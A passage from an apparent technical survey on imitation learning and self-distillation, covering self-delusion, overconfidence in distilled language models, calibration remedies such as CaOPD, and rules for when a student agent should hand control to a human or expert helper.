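A further problem is that a student with a memory can become nearly certain of its direction without learning anything about where the goal is. In the recordings from the track, an expert that has just stepped right is always on its way to a goal on the right. A student that learns this pattern takes its first step at random, with a probability of one half for each direction. If that step is to the right, the student gives "right" a probability near 1 for the following steps.

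Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize is, correctly gives each box a one-half probability of containing it. But if the model then picks box 1 at random, it predicts a prize with probability one instead of one half, because every box the expert opened contained a prize.

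With $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a_t$ for the actions so far and $o_t$ for their results, the model in effect computes

$$P(\theta \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_t \pi_E(a_t \mid \theta)\, P(o_t \mid \theta, a_t)$$

Including the factor $\pi_E(a_t \mid \theta)$ is correct while the expert is acting, because the expert chose $a_t$ with knowledge of $\theta$. When the student is acting, it must drop this factor because it chose $a_t$ without that knowledge, so only the results of its actions are evidence about $\theta$. In causal inference terms, the student must treat its own actions as interventions.

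*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that lets us calculate the size of the error. A machine has five levers. One pays out with probability 3/4, and each of the others with probability 1/4. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The student pulls one lever at random and sees whether it pays out.

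| Result of the student's first pull | Chance that this is the good lever, with its own choice counted as evidence | Correct chance |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

After a failure, the deluded student still rates this lever as the most likely to be good, at 33% compared with 17% for each of the others. In simulated runs, such students tended to repeat their first choice. Vuorio and colleagues note that the delusion is largest when the expert's actions reveal a lot about the hidden fact and the environment reveals little. If a single pull showed conclusively whether a lever was good, the student's own choice would hardly affect its estimate.

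Language models can make the same mistake. People who write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers usually know the menu, so the sentence is good evidence when a person wrote it. Ortega and colleagues imagine an assistant that guesses the sentence and then treats its guess as information about the restaurant. A model that states its confidence after answering can likewise treat its own answer as evidence, because answers in its training text often came from people who knew them.

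### What each remedy needs

Asking the expert what it would do in the student's own situations, as DAgger does, can correct self-delusion. Suppose the student pulls a lever at random and gets nothing, and the expert then shows what it would do next. Over many such cases, the lever the student pulled is the good one only 8% of the time, so the student learns to give its own choice no weight. Vuorio and colleagues credit Ortega's group with showing that this works in general.

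The paper's own method doesn't need the expert to answer questions. The student explores the environment, and a second network learns to infer the hidden fact from the results of the student's actions. Engineers then apply this network to the expert's recordings and train the student to act on the inferred fact. The method assumes that the fact stays the same throughout a run. The student isn't guaranteed to look for information efficiently, because it copies an expert that never had to look for it.

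Neither approach closes the imitation gap itself. If a student stands before the four doors and asks the expert what to do, the expert still points to the door with the reward of 2. To discover that the code is the better choice, the student needs rewards as well as an expert. ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, decides situation by situation which of the two to learn from. A helper network, which sees only what the student sees, learns by pure imitation. The weight on imitation is then

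$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

where $d(s)$ is the KL divergence between the expert's probabilities and the helper's, and $\alpha$ is a number the engineers choose. The rest of the weight, $1-w$, goes to learning by reward.

This comparison separates two cases that look the same in the student's confidence. If the expert has no preference about which side of a broken-down van to pass, it gives each side a probability of 0.5. The helper does too, so the distance between them is zero and the imitation weight is 1. If the expert's overhead map shows that one side is blocked, the expert chooses the other with a probability of 0.99. A helper that can't see the blockage still gives each side 0.5, so the distance is 0.64 and, with $\alpha = 5$, the weight drops to 0.04. Engineers who have the expert's full distribution can therefore tell its randomness from hidden information during training, but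 they can't do so from the finished student's confidence, which is 0.5 in both cases.

On the problem with the doors, ADVISOR earned an average reward of 1, the highest possible, compared with −0.59 for pure imitation and 0 for learning from reward alone. In a more realistic test, a simulated robot had to reach a given point in a building. ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reward alone. When the robot had to find an object instead, reward alone did slightly better than ADVISOR by the end of training (31.6% against 29.9%).

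For the tiger problem, Vuorio and colleagues assume that the student never observes rewards. They infer the rewards from the expert's behaviour, then compute the best policy for an agent that doesn't know where the tiger is. The expert never listens in the recordings, so the penalty for listening can't be inferred from them. The engineers have to estimate it, and how cautious the student becomes depends partly on their estimate.

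### One decision with two hidden facts

When the expert has information the student can't see, reverse KL can give very different results from forward KL. In the van example, suppose either the left or the right side is blocked, with equal probability. Only the expert knows which, and it often waits in either case.

| | Expert, right side blocked | Expert, left side blocked | Best student, forward KL | Best student, reverse KL |
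|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Right | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Wait | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.57 | 1.13 |

As at the junction, the best student averages the expert's probabilities under forward KL and takes their geometric mean under reverse KL. To see where the geometric mean comes from, write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the expert's two distributions. The average reverse KL is

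$$\sum_a q(a) \log q(a) - \sum_a q(a)\, \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p_1(a) + \log p_2(a)\big]$$

which is smallest when $q(a)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_1(a)\,p_2(a)}$. For "left" and "right" this is 0.077, and for "wait" it is 0.40. Dividing by their total of 0.554 gives the last column.

Waiting gains so much probability because reverse KL heavily penalises any action that the expert would almost never take under one of the two facts. The student ends up 72% confident in an action that the expert takes only 40% of the time and never prefers. Waiting may well be sensible for a driver that can't see which side is blocked, but the loss would favour a dangerous action just as strongly if the expert took it 40% of the time under both facts.

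The effect disappears if the expert never waits. Suppose it chooses the free side with probability 0.99 and the blocked side with probability 0.01. Both means then give the student 0.5 for each side. Even with reverse KL, the student therefore has 1 bit of entropy, the maximum for two actions, while the expert has 0.08 bits.

### An expert with the answer in its prompt

In self-distillation, the expert is the same language model as the student but has extra material in its prompt, such as a correct solution. The student writes an answer without this material, and the expert scores each token. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes students overconfident. In the paper, confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that the student writes at the end of every answer, not a value computed from token probabilities.

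Three propositions support the argument. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the expert's chance when it also has the material $z$.

The first proposition is that no student can work out $\mu_T(x,z)$ from the question alone. The student's prediction with the smallest squared error would be $\mu(x)$, its own success rate. The proof assumes that the expert's success rate, averaged over the possible materials, equals the student's. That would hold for a student that answers like the average of its expert, but a real model usually does better when it can see a solution.

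The second is that the expert's answers have lower entropy than answers given without $z$. In symbols,

$$H(A \mid X, Z) = H(A \mid X) - I(A; Z \mid X)$$

with $A$ for the answer. This is a standard identity, and the van obeys it: the expert's 1.04 bits are the forward-KL student's 1.57 minus the 0.53 bits that come from knowing which side is blocked. Zhang and colleagues then add that reverse KL forces the student to become as sharp as the expert. They argue for this step in words, without deriving it, and the version of the van example in which the expert never waits is a counterexample. Both students there are far less certain than the expert.

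The paper's third proposition is that helpful material makes the expert's success rate higher than the student's. If the student solves 40% of problems and the expert solves 95% when given the solution, a confidence that fits the expert is 55 points too high for the student. This makes the student overconfident only if its stated confidence follows the expert's success rate.

A simpler reason is that the expert's answer changes with the hidden material, while "Confidence: 1.0" may be likely whatever the material is. It is like "wait" in the van example, and both versions of KL preserve it. A student could then be split evenly between two answers, choose one at random and state complete confidence in it.

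A well-designed expert might avoid this, because it sees both the correct solution and the student's answer and could report low confidence when the two disagree. But in the fine-tuning prompt that Zhang and colleagues print, the example shown to the expert ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so part of the certainty may come from copying that line rather than from knowing the solution.

All of these averages assume that the student is trained on the same question with different hidden facts. If each question comes with only one solution, the student may memorise it, as in the earlier example of battle dates.

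### What the measurements show

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods of self-distillation on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, using chemistry questions and tasks that require choosing software tools. In SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), the expert receives a correct demonstration from the dataset. In SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), it receives a successful answer from the student's own attempts. In the table below, ranking is the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as zero, unlike in the AUROC. Each cell lists the values before training, after SDFT and after SDPO.

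| Student and task | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence gap (points) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.897 / 0.972 / 0.935 | 58.7 / 48.1 / 12.9 | 0.307 / 0.387 / 0.571 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 / 0.996 / 0.973 | 32.4 / 32.0 / 31.1 | 0.396 / 0.085 / 0.504 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 0.831 / 0.882 / 0.949 | 49.3 / 43.0 / 31.9 | 0.488 / 0.397 / 0.505 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 / 0.981 / 0.985 | 36.7 / 30.5 / 30.5 | 0.351 / 0.503 / 0.494 |

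Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose by more. With SDFT, for example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in science rose from 31.0% to 49.1%. The overconfidence gap therefore shrank in every comparison in Zhang and colleagues' own table, although they write that it grew. The students were still badly overconfident after distillation.

The evidence for harm is stronger in the ranking, but mixed. SDFT worsened ranking in two of the four settings and improved it in the other two, while SDPO improved it in all four. SDFT's worst case was Qwen3-8B in tool use, where ranking fell from 0.396 to 0.085. The student's Brier score there was 0.320, and a student that was right equally often but always stated 1.0 would have scored 0.324. Its stated confidence had become almost constant and gave hardly any information about which answers to check.

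Overconfidence can also arise without a well-informed expert. Zhang and colleagues trained both models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and uses no expert. In three of the four settings, the calibration error was higher after GRPO than after SDPO. They also found that stated confidence was near 1 after SDFT for all Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They describe this as part of a scaling law of miscalibration, but if confidence stays near 1 at every size, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows wherever a larger model is more accurate.

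### Replacing the expert's confidence with the student's success rate

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, CaOPD, keeps the expert's guidance on the answer but not on the confidence:

1. The student answers a question several times without the hidden material, eight times by default.
2. A program checks the answers, and the share that are correct becomes the target.
3. Engineers write this number over the confidence in a student answer and in the expert's prompt.
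4. The student then trains on the revised answer with the usual loss.

If the student gets a question right in three of eight attempts, it learns to state a confidence of 0.375, even though the expert could answer the question every time. As the student improves, it gets more of its new attempts right, and the target rises. Eight attempts allow nine possible targets, while a single attempt allows only 0 or 1. SDPO already produces several attempts per question, so the only added work is checking them. With SDFT, the additional attempts increase the compute needed for training.

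| Student and task | Accuracy, SDFT → with remedy | Overconfidence gap | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 49.1% → 50.0% | 48.1 → −11.8 | 0.387 → 0.599 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 67.6% → 70.6% | 32.0 → −0.7 | 0.085 → 0.555 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 45.2% → 44.8% | 43.0 → 8.1 | 0.397 → 0.568 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 67.6% → 72.1% | 30.5 → 17.0 | 0.503 → 0.580 |

The remedy greatly reduced overconfidence with little or no loss of accuracy, though it left Qwen3-8B underconfident in science. On the same science questions, two methods that instead penalise poor calibration during reinforcement learning reached 65.8% and 61.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the remedy combined with SDPO.

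A stricter test compares the remedied student with one that states the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, after every answer. In three of the four SDFT settings, the fixed-confidence student would have had a better Brier score. For Qwen3-8B in science, it would have scored 0.250, against 0.281 for the remedied student. With SDPO, the remedied student scored better in all four settings, so the remedy did more there than lower average confidence.

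The target is also the same for every answer to a given question. If three of eight attempts succeed, the student learns to state a confidence of 0.375 after both right and wrong answers. Its confidence can distinguish easy questions from hard ones, but this training doesn't teach it to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

The remedy's effect on confidence also didn't transfer reliably to another subject. After training with the remedy on science, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 0.954 in tool use and got 64.7% right, almost the same as before any training (0.971 and 64.7%). When it was trained on tool use and tested on science, it became underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.334 and 44.3% of questions right. Zhang and colleagues describe the remedy as teaching a general skill, but the first result doesn't support that.

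For tasks where no program can check the answers, the student's confidence target can be how often it agrees with the expert that saw the hidden material. In tests this worked nearly as well as checking the answers, with a calibration error in science of 0.271 compared with 0.266. But it brings back the expert's blind spots. If the expert brakes for a plastic bag and the student does the same in all eight attempts, the student would get a confidence target of 1.

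### Does training on unknown facts teach a model to guess?

The information hidden from the student can also be facts that a larger expert knows, rather than text in the expert's prompt. The student then trains on specific answers that it has no basis for, and never on "I don't know", because the expert had no need to write it.

Gekhman and colleagues studied this kind of training in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by fine-tuning a language model on factual questions and varying how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new answers more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided much of the harm.

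A student can guess with low confidence. If it spreads its probability over fifty possible years for an obscure battle, those probabilities show its uncertainty. But the reader sees only the year it happened to produce, in the same assured wording as a date it has learned.

In newer tests, Zhang and colleagues trained a student with SDFT on one subject and tested it on the other. The overconfidence gap had narrowed on the training subject, but it widened on the other subject in all four cases, by less than one point in three of them. In the fourth, training on tool use raised Olmo's mean confidence in science from 0.831 to 0.903, while its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%. A student that copied a well-informed expert's confidence without its knowledge would be expected to show this pattern, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of new facts from that of everything else in the training.

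Scoring can also encourage guessing, even when no expert is involved. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Kalai and others that language models behave like students in an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and any other response earns none, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing.

### When the student stops voicing doubt

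A model that solves a hard problem step by step often writes words like "wait" or "maybe" and then checks its work. An expert that has seen the solution rarely needs to. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved in one eighth to one half of its attempts. They gave the model different amounts of help and counted how often it used ten words that usually signal doubt.

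| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter answers explain much of the drop in doubt words, but not all of it, because the rate also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens without help to fewer than 5 with the full solution.

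The researchers then trained the student model on 800 correct answers written either without help or with the full solution in view. On the AIME 2024 competition, its accuracy was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and 20.2% after training on the guided ones. On an easier set of problems, the figures were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%. All the training answers were correct, so errors in them can't explain the difference. The guided answers relied on information that the student would not have when solving a new problem alone.

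An earlier paper from the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), trained two other models on 800 of their own correct answers without expressions of doubt. The models' scores on the same competition fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%. The competition has 30 problems, so these drops amount to only two and four problems, and their direction is more reliable than their size.

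Training on the student's own answers didn't prevent the loss of accuracy. With SDPO and the full solution in the expert's prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The harm was smaller when the expert saw a solution without its reasoning, and larger when the researchers updated the expert along with the student, because the student's increased confidence then carried over to the expert.

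To test whether losing the doubt words had itself helped lower accuracy, Kim and colleagues penalised them during GRPO, which involves no expert with hidden information. Accuracy fell again, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt does harm, but the answers also became shorter. A model that can't write "wait" or "check" may do less checking, and the student may mainly be losing the work that follows these words. Counting the words also doesn't show whether the doubt came in the right places, so the experiments measure a habit of reasoning and not calibration.

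Self-distillation had still improved accuracy in chemistry, while making answers shorter and less hesitant. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to how varied the questions were. The chemistry dataset had 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test questions were of the same types. The mathematics dataset had about 14,000 distinct problems, and the tests used problems from elsewhere.

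This explanation was tested within mathematics by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 problems. With up to 128, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and shortened the answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512, it scored lower than GRPO even on the training problems. On new competition problems, SDPO lowered the student's scores more when it had trained on fewer problems, and even with the full dataset the student scored lower than before training. A student doesn't need doubt to solve problems it has practised, so a high score on them doesn't show whether it has lost the habit of doubting that it needs for new ones.

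## When should a student's doubt make it ask for help?

Asking for help is worthwhile when it prevents more damage than it costs. Suppose a wrong action does damage $D$ and a request for help costs $k$ in time or attention. If the student would choose wrongly with probability $e_S$ and the helper with probability $e_H$, asking pays on average when

$$(e_S - e_H)\,D > k$$

Suppose a mistake does 100 units of damage, and the student errs 5% of the time and the helper 1%. Asking for help then prevents 4 units of damage on average, so it is worthwhile if asking itself does 1 unit of damage. If the helper would make the same mistakes as the student, asking prevents no damage.

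The student's probability for its chosen action is a poor guide to $e_S$. This probability is 0.5 at the broken-down van, where both choices are safe, and it can take any value on the verge, which never came up in training. Most methods for handing over control therefore measure how unfamiliar a situation is.

### Two signals of unfamiliarity

The first signal is ensemble disagreement, which is how much outputs differ among students trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. A version that takes less compute runs one network several times with dropout, which randomly switches off different parts each time.

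The second signal comes from random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018 to reward game-playing agents for reaching new situations. A network with fixed random weights turns each situation into meaningless numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers in the training situations. Its error is small in those situations and usually larger in others. In *Random Expert Distillation* (2019), Wang and colleagues trained the second network on an expert's recorded situations and actions, then rewarded a student for behaviour that kept the error low and therefore resembled the expert's.

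A linear network shows why both signals rise away from the data. Its output is $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ the weights. Any new input can be split into $x_\parallel$, a combination of recorded inputs, and $x_\perp$, which is perpendicular to all of them. Training by small steps changes the weights only along the recorded inputs, so the response to $x_\perp$ still comes from the random starting weights. If these are independent with variance $v$, and training fits the recordings exactly, the signals are on average

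$$\text{ensemble variance} = v\,\lVert x_\perp \rVert^2, \qquad \text{squared error of the copy} = 2v\,\lVert x_\perp \rVert^2$$

The factor of 2 arises because the random network and its copy each have their own starting weights.

Suppose one input measures how far the car is over the verge, and it was zero in every recording. Training never changes the weight on that input, so the students respond differently from one another when it is not zero.

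Deep networks follow this pattern only roughly. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) fitted a curve to eight points with several methods. By eye, the spread of ten networks' predictions looked much like the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

The linear case also shows two ways the signals can mislead. Any new feature raises them, even a billboard that is irrelevant to driving. A dangerous change doesn't raise them if it isn't visible in the input, as when ice looks like a wet road.

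Students trained on single noisy answers can disagree because of the noise, as Cui and Pei found. Training a second network to copy a fixed random network avoids this problem, because the random network always gives the same output for the same input. But if the second network learns to copy the random one everywhere, its error stays low in unfamiliar situations too.

Students may also make the same wrong guess outside their data, so agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) had the expert label only the situations with the highest disagreement. In a car-racing game, students learned to complete a lap in all five training runs when the expert labelled 20% of the situations this way, but in only two of five when the situations were chosen at random. With 40% labelled, random choice worked just as well. Occasionally the student was confidently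 wrong, so it requested no label, failed, and returned to the same situation without requesting one. When the researchers started with no recordings, 30 of 50 rounds failed in similar ways, which they suggest may be a sign of this loop.

### From predicted deviation to two thresholds

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho proposed in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), trains a second network, the safety policy, to predict whether the student's action will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. If it predicts that the difference will exceed the threshold, the expert takes over. Otherwise, the student acts. The prediction doesn't require asking the expert, but the safety policy needs its own training data and can be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

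EnsembleDAgger adds the condition that the student may act only if its doubt is at most $\chi$ and its discrepancy is at most $\tau$. Doubt is the variance among the ensemble's actions, and discrepancy is the squared difference between the ensemble's mean action and the expert's.

Suppose the action is how hard to brake, in metres per second squared, with $\chi = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.5$. With two wheels on the verge, a decision goes as follows:

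1. Five networks output 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their mean is 2.
2. Their variance is $(4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2$, which is above $\chi$.
3. The expert would brake at 2, so the discrepancy is zero.
4. The student fails the doubt condition, and the expert brakes.

A rule that checked only discrepancy would have let the student act, because the student's mean happened to match the expert's action. The table adds three situations that were common in training.

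| Situation | Networks' mean | Doubt | Expert | Discrepancy | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lorry ahead | 2.0 | 0.004 | 2.3 | 0.09 | Student |
| Two wheels on the verge | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | Expert |
| Sharp bend, badly learned | 1.0 | 0.004 | 3.0 | 4 | Expert |
| Plastic bag | 8.0 | 0.004 | 8.0 | 0 | Student |

The full rule requires the expert's action as an input, so it determines who acts during training but not how often the expert has to answer. Only the doubt condition can be used without the expert.

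Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions separately on the task of balancing a simulated pendulum. After an initial run by the expert, the student and the expert shared control for six runs of up to 100 steps, and the researchers repeated this procedure 30 times. The expert labelled every step under both conditions. A run counted as a failure if the pendulum reached a state from which even the expert couldn't recover.

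None of the 180 runs failed with the doubt condition alone, but some failed with the discrepancy condition alone at both thresholds tested. The stricter threshold reduced the failures, but the student then learned less. The discrepancy condition let the student act wherever it happened to agree with the expert, including in dangerous states, while the doubt condition kept it near situations the expert had labelled. The doubt condition also produced the better student, because it let the student move slightly beyond the familiar region before the expert took over.

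In a second test, on a simulated running robot, applying both conditions always improved the score during shared control. But the student itself learned better than with the doubt condition alone in only one of five settings, and only slightly.

Menda and colleagues give no method for choosing the thresholds, and one threshold may not suit a whole task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019) used dropout to predict when a simulated car was about to crash, mount the kerb or cross into the opposite lane. They added up the doubt over a short time window so that one noisy estimate wouldn't trigger a handover. How well doubt predicted trouble depended on whether the car had been told to turn or go straight, and they conclude that each command needs its own threshold.

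### Novelty and risk under a budget

A student can also fail in familiar situations that require precision. A robot arm can move through open space quite inaccurately, but a small error ruins its attempt to thread a ring over a peg. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combine ensemble disagreement, which they call novelty, with an estimate of risk:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,n}\big]$$

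Here $n$ is the number of steps until the student reaches the goal after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. If the student never reaches the goal, $\gamma^n$ counts as zero. A network learns $Q$ from recorded steps and from whether each one reached the goal.

Because of discounting, risk depends on how long success takes as well as on the chance of failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a student certain to succeed in 100 steps has a risk of 0.63. This matters little for the handover rule, which uses only how a situation's risk ranks against that of other situations.

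The engineers choose how often the student should ask for help, such as on 1% of steps. The novelty threshold is then set so that 1% of the situations the student has visited exceed it, and the risk threshold is set the same way. The human takes over when a situation exceeds either threshold. The student regains control only when its action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median, so that control doesn't switch back and forth.

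Hoque and colleagues tested the method on the ring-and-peg task in simulation. Every method started with 30 human demonstrations, and the interactive ones then trained for 10,000 steps. The table gives average handovers and human actions per successful training run. "Alone" and "with help" refer to tests after training.

| Method | What triggers a handover | Handovers | Human actions | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 |
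|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | – | – | – | 24 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted deviation | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted deviation, stricter return | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | The human's judgement | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 | 20 |
| Novelty only | Novelty | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 | 18 |
| Risk only | Risk | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 | 12 |

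ThriftyDAgger produced the best student and never failed when help was available. But the human kept control for longer after each handover, so ThriftyDAgger's student learned from about twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger's. Some of its advantage may come from the additional data. SafeDAgger had the most handovers, and without help its student did no better than plain copying, although the paper says all the interactive methods substantially outperformed plain copying.

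The budget also allowed more handovers than it seems to. Novelty triggered them at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, or nearly 2% in total.

In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for LazyDAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger. People also found more matching pairs (33.0, compared with 20.9 and 17.7) because the robots interrupted them less often.

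### A student that defers when its models of the expert disagree

The guarantees for plain DAgger assume that a run can restart after a mistake, but a car that crashes on a real road can't start again. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves results for a student that has only one endless run and learns while it acts.

The student keeps a list of possible expert policies, each with a weight for how well it explains the expert's actions so far. It takes a policy seriously if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked policies. For each action, the student uses the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the student asks the expert with the remaining probability $\theta$:

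$$\pi_S(a) = \min_{\pi \,\in\, \text{top policies}} \pi(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \pi_S(a)$$

Suppose two policies with equal weight remain.

| | Broken-down van (left, right) | Foggy roundabout (enter, wait) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Probability of asking | 0 | 0.8 |

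The average prediction is the same in both situations, but the student asks for help only at the roundabout. At the van, it has already learned that the expert chooses at random, so an answer would give it no new information.

The rule also limits how likely each action is. As long as the expert's true policy $\pi_E$ is among the top policies, the minimum can't exceed $\pi_E(a)$, so the student itself chooses action $a$ with at most that probability. When the student asks, the expert chooses $a$ with probability $\pi_E(a)$. The total chance of the action is therefore at most $(1+\theta)\,\pi_E(a)$, which is zero for any action the expert would never take.

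Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy always stays among the top policies with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. They also bound the amount of asking. With $|A|$ for the number of actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big)$$

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the student may never stop asking. Another theorem shows that events that would be extremely unlikely if the expert always acted remain unlikely when the student acts.

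These bounds are far too loose to predict how a real system will behave. In the paper's example, a student recommends restaurants to three fussy clients and considers 531,441 possible expert policies, with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. If all policies start with equal weight, the bound on the sum is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. In 20 simulations, no client left, and the student asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Clients needed a recommendation in only three eighths of those steps, so the student asked in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

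The results depend on the expert's true policy being on the student's list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since any model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. Engineers must also choose $\alpha$ well below $w$, and they can only estimate $w$. The theorem about unlikely events also assumes that an action has the same effect whether the student or the expert chooses it.

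### Alarms for an operator with limited attention

Human helpers can't answer every request, and they need time to understand a problem. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition in running a simulated power grid that included both limits. Each alarm the agent raised used one unit of the operator's attention budget, which recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. If the grid failed, an alarm counted only if the agent had raised it 10 to 60 minutes earlier, ideally 35. A blackout without a valid alarm lost the agent 200 points, while completing a scenario without a blackout earned 100.

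The two best agents each completed 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner raised a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In most of the other blackouts, the alarm came too late, often because an attack on a high-voltage line had brought the grid down within minutes. In one case, the runner-up raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and had too little attention left to raise another.

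The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over all its scenarios. Most were therefore not followed by a blackout. Some may have marked real dangers that the agent then averted, but an operator would still have had to look into them.

The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions, simulated the most promising ones, and raised an alarm only if none would relieve the overload. The runner-up relied largely on rules about overloaded and disconnected lines, together with a learned estimate of whether an alarm was appropriate. Neither agent was simply a distilled student, and their alarms didn't depend on a network's confidence.

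Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. In 24 scenarios that all ended in failure, the rule gave valid warnings in 14 with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 with a more capable agent that could repair some overloads. Its alarms wasted attention on problems the more capable agent could solve. Simulating possible further line failures raised the figures to 21 and 13. A useful alarm has to reflect both how dangerous the situation looks and what the particular agent can handle.

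### A fallback controller with a tested threshold

In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) uses a mathematical optimiser as the helper. The agent it helps controls generators, batteries and other equipment in a local power grid, and was trained by reinforcement learning rather than distilled from an expert. Several other neural networks predict the distribution of future rewards for the agent's chosen action. If their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the optimiser takes over and computes an action from an explicit model of the grid.

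To set the threshold, Zhang uses situations kept out of training in which the agent did much worse than a reference controller. If there are 100 of these and the engineers accept missing 10%, they set the threshold so that only the ten with the least disagreement fall below it. This directly limits missed dangers in the calibration data, but not unnecessary handovers.

The tests used a network with 907 connection points and new episodes with unfamiliar conditions.

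| Accepted share of misses | Episodes with fallback | Excess constraint cost removed in critical situations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The constraint cost measures violations of the power network's voltage and load limits. The optimiser removed most of the excess, but it was needed in most episodes. The threshold may also miss more than the accepted share of cases if real conditions differ from the artificial disturbances used for calibration.

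Disagreement was only slightly better than conventional novelty detectors at recognising unfamiliar conditions (AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.97 to 0.98). It was much better at identifying which unfamiliar episodes would go badly, with a rank correlation with the loss of reward of 0.61, compared with −0.22 to −0.16 for the conventional detectors. In this network, the least familiar conditions were evidently not the most harmful, and predictions of reward helped tell them apart.

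### When the helper has the same blind spot

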